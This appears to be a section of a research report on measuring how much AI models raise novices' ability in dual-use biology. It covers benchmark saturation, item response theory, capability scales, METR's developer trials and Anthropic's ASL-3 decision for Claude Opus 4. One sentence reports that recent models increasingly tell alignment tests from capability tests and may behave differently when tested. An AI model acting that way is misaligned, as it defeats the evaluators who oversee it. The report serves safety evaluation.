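Assuming that uplift never falls with capability requires a ranking of models by capability. Level-set methods also require the distances between models on a capability scale, because their kernel uses those distances. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams, can produce such a scale. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at RAND applied the theory to tests of dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that can serve both medicine and weapons.

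RAND wanted to know what AI can do now that it couldn't do before. Many of the benchmark tasks no longer help answer that, but others still distinguish between models. Recent gains have come mostly on difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

### How item response theory works

A percentage score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Item response theory starts from the full table of right and wrong answers, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question on the same scale. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

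P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. The discrimination factor a sets how steeply the chance rises with ability.

The table shows four invented questions and three models, with abilities of 1, 2 and 3.

| Question | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 |
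|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 1.5 | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Well matched | 2 | 1.5 | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| Badly worded | 2 | 0.3 | 43% | 50% | 57% |
| Very hard | 6 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Only the well-matched question separates the three models clearly. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same percentage score can also get different ability estimates. In this version of the theory, a right answer to a high-discrimination question counts for more.

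A question's *information*, the amount it reveals about a model's ability, is a²P(1 − P). For the model with ability 2, the well-matched question has an information of 0.56 and the easy one 0.0055, so about a hundred easy questions provide as much information as one well-matched question. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, a formula that Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement* gives for American school tests. The standard error is 0.13 with 100 well-matched questions but 1.3 with 100 easy ones, more than the distance between neighbouring models in the table.

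Adding up information this way assumes that, once we know a model's ability, its answers to different questions are independent. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against this assumption in the results of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. For example, if 200 questions come in groups of five about the same experiment, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 questions provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. The true standard error is then about 1.7 times the one calculated by assuming independence.

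RAND found that recent gains came on difficult tasks. This is partly to be expected, since a model that already answers the easy questions can improve only on the others. But the finding also shows why the total score is a poor guide. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions, which models get right 99% of the time, and 20 hard ones. If success on the hard questions triples from 20% to 60%, the total rises only from 83% to 91%. The idea that the hard questions are the ones that matter for risk is still a theory, and testing it would require trials with both models that can solve them and models that can't.

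### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be saturated. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, came to the same conclusion about the publicly described biorisk benchmarks, but added that it is hard to know what this implies for actual risk.

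The Virology Capabilities Test is a partial exception. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and the top score on the test's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that by 2026 the best models scored about 52%, well above the experts. The curve of score against capability is steepest near 50%, so the test still separates one model from another. The same paper lists OpenAI's long-form questions on biological threats as saturated and excludes them as a main indicator of risk.

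Here is what happens on a test of 200 independent questions, all with the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1.5, as models improve.

| Ability above the test's difficulty | Expected score | Expected wrong answers | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 82% | 36 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 95% | 9 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The first unit of ability adds 32 points to the score, and the last adds less than one. A model with an ability of 4 has a 61% chance of a perfect score, and the usual method estimates infinite ability from a perfect score.

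Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. If the key is entirely correct, a score of 96% puts a model 2.1 units above the test's difficulty. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect model scores only 97%, and a score of 96% puts a model 3.0 units above the test's difficulty. The same error rate would hardly matter near the middle of the curve.

For a method like CLoVER, a flat benchmark has a bias that keeps growing in size. If uplift rises by 0.4 with each generation of models, as in the earlier worked calculation, and a trial has corrected the benchmark perfectly for a model near the ceiling, then two generations later the corrected reading is almost the same but the true uplift is 0.8 higher. That error is larger than the threshold for a doubling, 0.69. CLoVER also assumes that bias and truth are independent, but here the bias becomes more negative by almost as much as the truth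 rises. A saturated test can still be useful if the crossing point lies well inside its range, because a near-perfect score then indicates that a model is above the threshold, though not by how much.

### A common scale across benchmarks

The obvious response is to bring in a harder benchmark before the old one is exhausted. SecureBio argues that this gives an unbroken chain of measurements as long as some models take both tests, though each test then has less time to be validated before its retirement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a chain for AI in general. They used the curve from item response theory but applied it to average scores on whole benchmarks:

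score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its slope, and σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). RAND fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but they overlap enough to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, because the predicted scores stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 a year.

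The common capability scale predicts METR's estimates of models' "time horizons", which weren't used to build it. This is good evidence that the scale measures something real. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Capability on the scale explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare. Other work also gives some support for a common scale. Hardy and colleagues found that benchmarks are more closely related than current reporting assumes, and Cai observes that trends in biology evaluations seem to line up with trends in other domains.

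The scale has some drawbacks for locating a biological threshold, though. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and none of the 38 benchmarks tests dual-use biology. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its influence on the scale. Most models score near zero on the newest benchmarks, at the flat bottom of the curve, so the method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

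### Equal scores and unequal biology

Ho and colleagues put o3 and Grok 4, a model from xAI, at the same capability, 2.51. Any function that predicts uplift from that scale has to give the two models the same uplift. That is not a safe assumption, because models with equal general scores aren't equally good at everything. Anthropic's models do better than the scale predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's show the opposite pattern. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analyzed much the same data and found a second component in the scores, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, and named it "Claudiness".

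Developers can create similar differences in biology on purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) describes a model specialised for life-sciences research, which OpenAI offers to vetted organisations. A scale built mostly from mathematics and reasoning could easily underestimate such a model's ability in biology. Performance can also vary within biology. When SecureBio tested pre-release versions of a model, the newer version got top scores on written biology questions but not on tasks that required it to act as an agent, though refusals limited what the testers could conclude.

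Cai's observation about trends doesn't settle whether there is one capability scale, because a correlation can be strong across all models but weak among the best. Correlations between tests depend on how much the test-takers vary, a point that *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) takes from research on human intelligence. Suppose biology skill equals general capability plus a model-specific part with a standard deviation of 0.2. Among models whose general capability has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between general capability and biology skill is 0.93. But Ho and colleagues' top ten models are all within about 0.2 units of each other, which suggests a standard deviation near 0.07. Among those models, the correlation would be only 0.33. A general score is least informative about biology for the top models, which are the ones developers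 have to make decisions about.

We can write a model's uplift as

uplift = g(x) + u

where g(x) is now the average uplift of models at x, and u is whatever is particular to the model, such as its knowledge of virology, its willingness to answer or its skill at explaining. Unless u is always zero, two models at the same x can be on opposite sides of the threshold, and no crossing point on x separates safe models from dangerous ones. If u has a standard deviation of 0.3 and g rises by 0.4 per generation, the range in which a model could plausibly be on either side is about three generations wide. More trials of other models would not narrow it, even if they revealed g exactly.

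A developer could still look for the score x at which only 5% of models would exceed the threshold. With these numbers, it would have to act when the average model at that score multiplies people's success by 1.22, although the threshold is a doubling. The developer would first need to estimate the spread of u by running trials on several models with nearly the same x.

One remedy is to use more than one axis. Ai2, an AI research institute, separates several capabilities in its BenchMIRT project, which covers 100 models and more than 34,000 questions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks taken by 192 models and needed three factors to describe the results. Those benchmarks measure how safely models behave, not what they know about biology, but behaviour also affects uplift because a novice gains little from a model that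 refuses to answer.

Level-set methods can work with several axes, as they did on the lake, but the crossing point then becomes a boundary. Its shape depends on whether strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. A model that knows little virology but is very good at searching the literature might help a novice as much as one with the opposite profile, or the novice might need a model with both skills. Finding out which is true would take many more trials, and bisection would no longer be enough.

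A scale made only from biology questions would keep the problem one-dimensional, and Ho and colleagues' method can be applied to a selected set of benchmarks. Such a scale seems the better choice for a developer who can afford only a few trials. It would reduce the spread of u but not eliminate it, since SecureBio's results differed between written and agentic tasks even within biology.

### Models that don't exist yet

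Evaluators can run trials only on models that companies have built, so they can't request one with a capability of 2.20 to fill a gap in the data. Outside evaluators have even fewer models to choose from. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that their access varies by developer and that companies often define the scope of testing.

A more serious problem is that every existing model may be below the threshold. Finding the crossing point then requires extrapolating beyond the data. A Gaussian process does this poorly, because far from any measurement its estimate returns to the value assumed at the start. Suppose the starting value is zero and an exact trial finds a log uplift of 0.60, just below the threshold for a doubling. With the smooth kernel used in the worked calculation, the estimate is 0.36 for a model one length scale more capable and 0.08 for a model two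 length scales more capable. The intervals around these estimates would be wide, but the estimates fall as capability rises, which is the wrong direction. A user can prevent this by adding a rising trend, but predictions for future models then come mostly from that assumed trend.

Capability alone has been hard to extrapolate. Ho and colleagues chose September 2024 as a hard case and calculate that someone who extended the trend then would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers began training models to reason at length before answering. In their data, the rate of improvement also roughly doubles from April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, although their method detected a change in 38% of simulations that had none. Those forecasts used a long series of measured models. A forecast of the next model's uplift would have only one or two trials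 to draw on, and would have to predict both the model's capability and how that capability affects people.

### Checkpoints, smaller models and restricted tools

Developers can get more data points than they have released models. They save checkpoints, which are copies of a model at earlier stages of training, and many sell smaller versions of their main models. They can also restrict a model by turning off its web search or limiting how long it reasons. Outside evaluators can sometimes get access to checkpoints, as SecureBio did when it tested pre-release versions.

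These variants would be most useful together in one trial. The organisers could randomly assign people to several versions of the same model and see how uplift changes with capability while holding the tasks, the participants and much of the model's style constant, which separate trials of unrelated models can't do. If uplift didn't change across a wide range of capability, that would suggest that something other than the model limits novices.

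But every variant needs its own group of participants, and extra points in the middle of the range add little. Suppose a trial measured log uplift for GPT-4, with a capability score of 1.60, and GPT-5, with a score of 2.65, each with an independent standard error of 0.32. The slope of a line through the two results would have a standard error of 0.43 per unit of capability. Adding two more groups, using models evenly spaced between those two, would reduce it only to 0.41. Even with all four groups, the 95% interval for a model one year ahead of GPT-5, at 3.20, would run from the predicted risk ratio divided by 2.5 to that ratio multiplied by 2.5. If the predicted ratio were 2, the interval would be 0.8 to 5, even if the relationship really is a straight line.

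The variants may also differ in important ways from a model that is actually weaker. GPT-4o mini scores 1.66, close to the original GPT-4's 1.60, but it is a small model built with later methods and may have less specialist knowledge than its general score suggests. An early checkpoint may not yet be able to hold a conversation, so a novice could get little from it even if it had learned a lot of biology. A strong model without web search is not equivalent to a weaker model with it, and the tools and prompting available to users change over time.

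A curve measured on one family of models may not apply to the next. Even the simpler relationship between training compute and capability varies between families. In Ho and colleagues' data, ten times as much compute raised capability by about 0.41 in Meta's first Llama family, 0.46 in the second and 0.28 in Llama 3.1. They distrust the last figure, which they can't explain, and each family has only four models. If the relationship between capability and uplift varies as much, smaller versions of today's models could give a precise slope that is wrong for their successors. All these variants are also weaker than the best model a developer already has, so none of them extends the range of capability upwards.

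## Changing models and changing people: the laboratory transcripts and METR's developer trials

AI models, the tools around them and the people who use them all change, unlike the reactor, so a human-uplift trial may be out of date by the time its results appear. A later study of the laboratory trial's records gives some idea of how well the trial's result still applies.

### What the laboratory records revealed

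For one of the trial's core tasks, assembling DNA, participants first had to choose materials and a method, which they could do at a computer. Hong and colleagues credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing the right materials because their requests included them. Only 12 people then completed the task. This suggested that AI could tell novices what to do, but most of them lacked the manual skill to do it.

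Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND read the conversations with the models and checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Many people had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 who requested any, 27 used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 did. The success rate for the hands-on part among people who made the right choices was therefore 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

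The models' incorrect advice led to some of the wrong choices, but a wrong choice doesn't prove the advice was wrong, since people can ignore good advice or never ask for it. The 41% may be too high for the group as a whole, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made. The newer models also give much more reliable answers to badly written prompts. This may matter more to novices than the corrected mistakes, because people who don't know a subject tend to write poor prompts about it.

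A rough calculation shows how much the result might have changed with better advice. In the control group, 14 of 76 people completed this task. Suppose a newer model had led all 60 people in the AI group to the right choices. If the 31 who had chosen wrongly then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people with AI would have completed the task, and the risk ratio would have been 1.75 instead of 0.85. At half that rate, the risk ratio would have been 1.30.

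Both figures are guesses about one task out of three. Rodriguez and colleagues examined these decisions partly because they expected models to be able to help with them, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. People who get past an early mistake may also run into a later problem that nobody reached in 2025. Even if the true ratio were 1.75, a new trial of the same size would typically give a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 3.1. The re-analysis is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it can't show whether they have reached a doubling.

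Other findings about language models have also become outdated quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They estimate that 44% of the findings had expired by the end of that period, meaning the effect had shrunk to a fifth of its published size or less. Another 34% had weakened. In 2023, for example, researchers found that ChatGPT had invented 55% of the references in its literature reviews, but recent models rarely invent any.

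Most of the expired findings describe mistakes that newer models no longer make, and wrong advice in the laboratory is this kind of mistake. Queen and Zou only had to send old prompts to new models, but researchers need new participants to update an uplift trial.

### Developers who were slower with AI

Software offers the best evidence of uplift changing over time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed.

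The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of nearly 40%. Even after finishing the work, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. According to Fortune, the result also surprised the researchers who ran the study.

Benchmark scores had also suggested a large benefit. One reason for the mismatch may be that people would reject some of the work that passes automated tests. METR's *Notes* describe a check on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, in which the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

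METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the following estimates.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

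The returning developers went from slower with AI to faster, a change of 0.37 on the log scale, or just over half the distance from no effect to a doubling. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the interval for this change runs from about 0.05 to 0.69. But METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

### People who won't work without AI

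More developers than before refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

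Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI would cut the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is 26%. If the developer withholds 30 of those 40, the trial can estimate the saving only on the remaining 70 tasks, where it averages about 16%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

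METR therefore thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. It adds that the problem seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which could be another reason some developers are missing.

The work had also become harder to compare. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once or did something unrelated while an agent worked, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Comparing times also doesn't measure differences in quality, and some developers said their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in the amount of documentation or tests.

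Asking people how much AI helps them would avoid most of these difficulties, but people can misjudge the effect. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR is sceptical of a gain that large, with good reason, since the developers in its original trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster.

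A laboratory trial of novices partly avoids these problems because the organisers set the tasks, so participants can't withhold the ones they dislike. But people who use AI every day might still refuse to join because they could be assigned to the control group, or drop out if they were. Those who stayed might be unusually good at working without AI, which would raise the control group's success rate and make uplift look smaller.

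### Four reasons for a change in uplift

Uplift depends on two success rates, and both can change with time:

uplift(x, t) = ln s₁(x, t) − ln s₀(t)

Here s₁ is the success rate at time t for people with a model of capability x, and s₀ is the rate for people without it. Using a curve g(x) that depends only on capability means assuming that s₀ stays fixed and s₁ changes only when the model does.

The table starts from the earlier example of a 20% success rate without AI and 30% with it. Each of the four hypothetical changes would by itself raise the ratio of these rates from 1.5 to 2.

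| Change | Success with the model | Success without it | Risk ratio | Would rerunning the benchmark show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | |
| A new model replaces the old one | 40% | 20% | 2.0 | Yes |
| The old model gets better tools and prompts | 40% | 20% | 2.0 | Only if the testers use them too |
| Users become more skilled | 40% | 20% | 2.0 | No |
| People become worse at working without AI | 30% | 15% | 2.0 | No |

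A developer who reruns the benchmark only when a new model comes out would miss most of these changes. Each change would increase the benchmark's bias, even though the model and its score stayed the same.

**Tools and prompting.** Righetti notes in the retrospective for METR that outside companies may need months to build better tools for a model. The developer can also change the system around the model after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to the same 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. In one week, the share of harmless prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37% to 57%, while it still refused almost all the hazardous ones. Over about a month, the share of hazardous prompts that Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% to about 80%. SecureBio attributes both shifts to the filters around the models,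 so an uplift trial run through the public version of Grok 4.7 could have given different results in October and November. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, and METR finds that recent ones are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests.

**Users' skill.** The people in the laboratory trial who never uploaded a photograph to a model might get more from the same models after another year of everyday practice. But practice should matter less with the newer models if they do handle bad prompts better.

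**The baseline.** In the last row of the table, people with the model succeed no more often than before, but the ratio still reaches 2. If the group without AI improved instead, from 20% to 25%, the ratio would fall to 1.2. That could happen if ordinary search engines gave better AI-written answers and the trial's rules allowed people to read them. The danger from people who have the model would be the same in both cases.

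*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) shows that even brief use of AI can lower this baseline. In randomised trials, 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension problems. Those who had AI for about ten minutes and then lost it did worse, and gave up more often, than those who had never had it. The drop may be temporary, and these tasks are much simpler than laboratory work. Still, a similar effect could bias studies in which the same people alternate between working with AI and without it. METR's developers did this, as did the ten people who answered most of the questions in the computer-based biology study. If using AI made them worse at working without it, those studies overstated uplift.

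The change in the baseline also affects how developers can apply their thresholds. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, but taking AI away from someone who has relied on it for years doesn't make them equivalent to someone working in 2021. Measuring uplift against that baseline will become harder as fewer people remain who have worked mostly without AI.

Between METR's two trials, the models improved, coding agents became common, developers gained experience, and many lost the habit of working without AI. The trials can't show how much each of these four changes contributed to the shift of 0.37. The ten people who came back were also willing to do half their work without AI, and the other six may not have been.

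Developers also told METR that they now chose different kinds of tasks, ones that suited AI. METR therefore distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before, uplift on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work, and shows that the three can differ widely. A trial with a fixed task measures the first, so a weapons trial of this kind would miss a novice who used AI to find an easier route to the same harm.

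### Comparing an old model with a new one

METR's follow-up lists several ways to redesign the trial. METR could run shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, or give everyone the same task. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but this would discourage even more people from joining, and differences in skill between developers would add noise. It could also study records of how people already use AI, but these lack a randomly chosen comparison group.

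METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that compared two AI models and had no group working without AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

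This design solves the recruitment problem, since everybody gets a capable model. It also removes the changing baseline. If s₀ is the same for both groups, it cancels when we subtract one uplift from the other:

uplift(new) − uplift(old) = ln s₁(new) − ln s₁(old)

That leaves the difference between two points on the curve, which is what a developer needs to estimate the slope. But the developer also needs at least one comparison with people who have no AI to place the curve relative to the threshold. A model that makes people 1.8 times as fast as its predecessor did could raise uplift from 1.0 to 1.8 or from 3.0 to 5.4.

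The laboratory trial could supply that comparison. Righetti thinks one of its most useful results was the success rate of novices without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Later trials could compare each new model with the previous one, and the developer could add up the differences on the log scale. This would keep the baseline at 2025, even if suitable control groups later became impossible to recruit.

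Each comparison adds noise, however. Suppose the starting estimate has a standard error of 0.32, like the trial's pooled estimate, and each of three later comparisons has a standard error of 0.2. The standard error of the total is

√(0.32² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.47

The total also assumes that the tasks and the participants stay similar from one trial to the next. If users become more skilled, the later trial must also include the old model, so that equally skilled users work with both models. Companies would then have to keep old models available, with their old tools and filters.

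### Delay and the pace of progress

The laboratory trial began in June 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, about eight months later. Righetti says that AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is one measure of eight months of progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months for tasks that mostly involve software. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(8/3.6), or about 4.7, in eight months. The results of a trial that took eight months today would therefore describe models with about a fifth of the time horizon of the newest ones.

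Growth appears slightly slower over the longer record. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, compared with about one hour in March 2025. That is a doubling every 4.2 months, if the newer, harder tasks are comparable with the older ones. At that rate, horizons would grow 3.7-fold in eight months.

Nobody knows how quickly biological uplift grows. A model that can work alone for several times as long doesn't necessarily make a novice several times as likely to succeed, and the consultants in Merali's trial produced work of much the same quality whichever model they used. But the delay matters even if growth is much slower. Suppose uplift rises by 0.4 on the log scale during a trial, the same invented figure the worked calculation uses for one generation of models. A developer who wants safeguards in place by the time uplift reaches 0.69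 would then have to act on a trial result of 0.29, a risk ratio of 1.34, which is lower than the laboratory trial's pooled estimate of 1.42.

Safeguards also take time to build. Righetti estimates that recent filters for chemical and biological questions took teams of software engineers months to build, and argues that companies should develop such safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary. Companies could then switch them on as soon as a trial gave cause for concern.

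Righetti also suggests a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting people and give them new models as they came out. This would save the months of preparation before each trial, and every model would have a control group from the same period. But the estimate for each model would be less precise. Suppose 153 people take part over a year, with success rates of 20% without AI and 30% with it. The standard error of the log risk ratio is 0.29 if the organisers test one model all year, and 0.58 if they switch models every three months and analyse each quarter separately.

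### Discounting old trials

Statisticians call a quantity that changes over time *non-stationary*. (In writing on Gaussian processes, the word can also describe a function that varies more sharply in some parts of its range than in others.) A *time-varying Gaussian process* deals with such a quantity by giving old measurements less weight. It adds the date of each measurement to the kernel:

k((x, t), (x′, t′)) = k(x, x′) · λ^|t − t′|

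The first factor is the ordinary kernel, which depends on how similar two models are. In the second factor, |t − t′| is the number of months between two measurements, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the time between measurements makes no difference. With λ = 0.944, the correlation halves every year and is 0.63 after eight months.

The formula describes a quantity that keeps a fraction λ of its value each month and gains a new random part just large enough to keep its overall spread the same. After a long time, almost none of the old value remains, so an old measurement has little effect on the estimate, which returns to whatever the user assumed at the start.

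In the worked calculation, one trial put the benchmark's bias at 0.32 and reduced the standard deviation of that bias from 0.50 to 0.27. A newer model with a benchmark reading of 1.20 therefore had a corrected uplift of 0.88. If the correlation halves every year and the trial is eight months old, the estimated bias shrinks to 0.32 × 0.63 = 0.20 and its standard deviation rises to 0.42. The corrected uplift becomes 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 1.83, which corresponds to a ratio between 1.2 and 6.2.

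The corrected figure rose from 0.88 to 1.00 without any new evidence. As the trial ages, the method goes back to relying on the benchmark, because the developer's original best guess, which nothing in the trial supports, was a bias of zero.

This example accounts only for the passage of time. A newer model usually differs from the tested one in capability too, and the kernel then multiplies the two correlations. If the two models are one length scale apart in capability, the correlation from capability is 0.61 and the combined correlation is 0.61 × 0.63 = 0.38. The trial then reduces the standard deviation only from 0.50 to 0.47.

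Discounting works well when measurements are plentiful. If a probe in a lake takes a reading every hour, a method that relies mostly on the past week still has more than a hundred readings. Uplift trials are far too rare for discounting to work this well. The next table is based on researchers running two trials a year indefinitely, each with a standard error of 0.32, and publishing each result eight months after measuring it. For simplicity, it leaves out differences in capability.

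| Time for the correlation to halve | Standard deviation of the bias at the date of the latest trial | Standard deviation when its results come out | Value of all the trials by then, in new trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| One year | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| Six months | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The last column gives the number of new trials, with immediate results, that would provide the same information. If the correlation halves every year, decades of trials provide about a fifth as much information as one new trial by the time the latest results come out. At $1.9 million each, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million and reduce the standard deviation of the bias only from 0.50 to 0.42. If the bias were constant, ten trials would reduce the standard deviation to 0.10.

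Publishing faster would help more than running more trials. If the correlation halves every year, publishing results after two months instead of eight would lower the standard deviation at publication from 0.42 to 0.32. With an eight-month delay, even unlimited participants couldn't bring it below 0.39, because the results would measure the bias exactly, but as it was eight months earlier.

The user also has to choose λ. Estimating it requires repeated trials of similar people on the same tasks at different dates. Even then, two trials with standard errors of 0.32 would often differ by 0.45 through noise alone. The closest thing to a repeated measurement comes from the ten developers who took part in both of METR's trials. Their shift of 0.37 suggests that uplift can change a good deal within a year, but programming differs from laboratory biology, and METR distrusts the later figure.

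A time-varying Gaussian process treats rises and falls of the same size, relative to the starting assumption, as equally likely. That seems wrong for uplift if new models, better tools and more skilled users mostly push it upwards. Adding a rising trend would keep old trials useful for longer, because a developer could adjust their results for the time that had passed. But the adjustment would depend on how much uplift rises each year, which nobody has measured for novices in a laboratory.

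## Claude Opus 4 and the decision to act without a located threshold

In May 2025, a month before Active Site's laboratory trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, ASL-3 was for models that reached its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic wrote that it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 had passed this threshold but couldn't rule it out. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo called the release the policy's first real test.

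As Anthropic explained in its announcement, the policy required the higher standard if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. At the same time, Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older ASL-2 safeguards. Both models went through the same tests, so comparing them helps to show which results mattered.

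### The evidence on Opus 4

Anthropic divides its tests into "rule-out" tests, where a poor score shows that a model is below a threshold, and "rule-in" tests, where a good score shows that it is above. Most are rule-out tests, because ruling in usually requires a human-uplift trial. The table gives the main automated results for ASL-3.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
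|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close on three |
| Evading DNA-order screening | A working design that evades several screens | Not reached | Not reached |

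These results conflict. Opus 4 passed the rule-in level on one virology task but was far below the threshold on the weapons questions, where it did slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic considered the Virology Capabilities Test saturated because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the models for three days and thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain steps towards a weapon, but they found that both models made errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

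In the uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% without AI, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, so the ratios to the score without AI were 1.70 and 2.53.

Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it close enough to 2.8 that it couldn't rule out ASL-3, though it thought Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar for ASL-3.

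### How much the small trial could show

Anthropic reported scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group, 63% ± 13% for Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% for Sonnet 4. The margins can mean several things, and the chance that the true ratio is above 2.8 depends on the meaning. The next table gives that chance under three readings, assuming nine people per group and a bell curve on the log scale.

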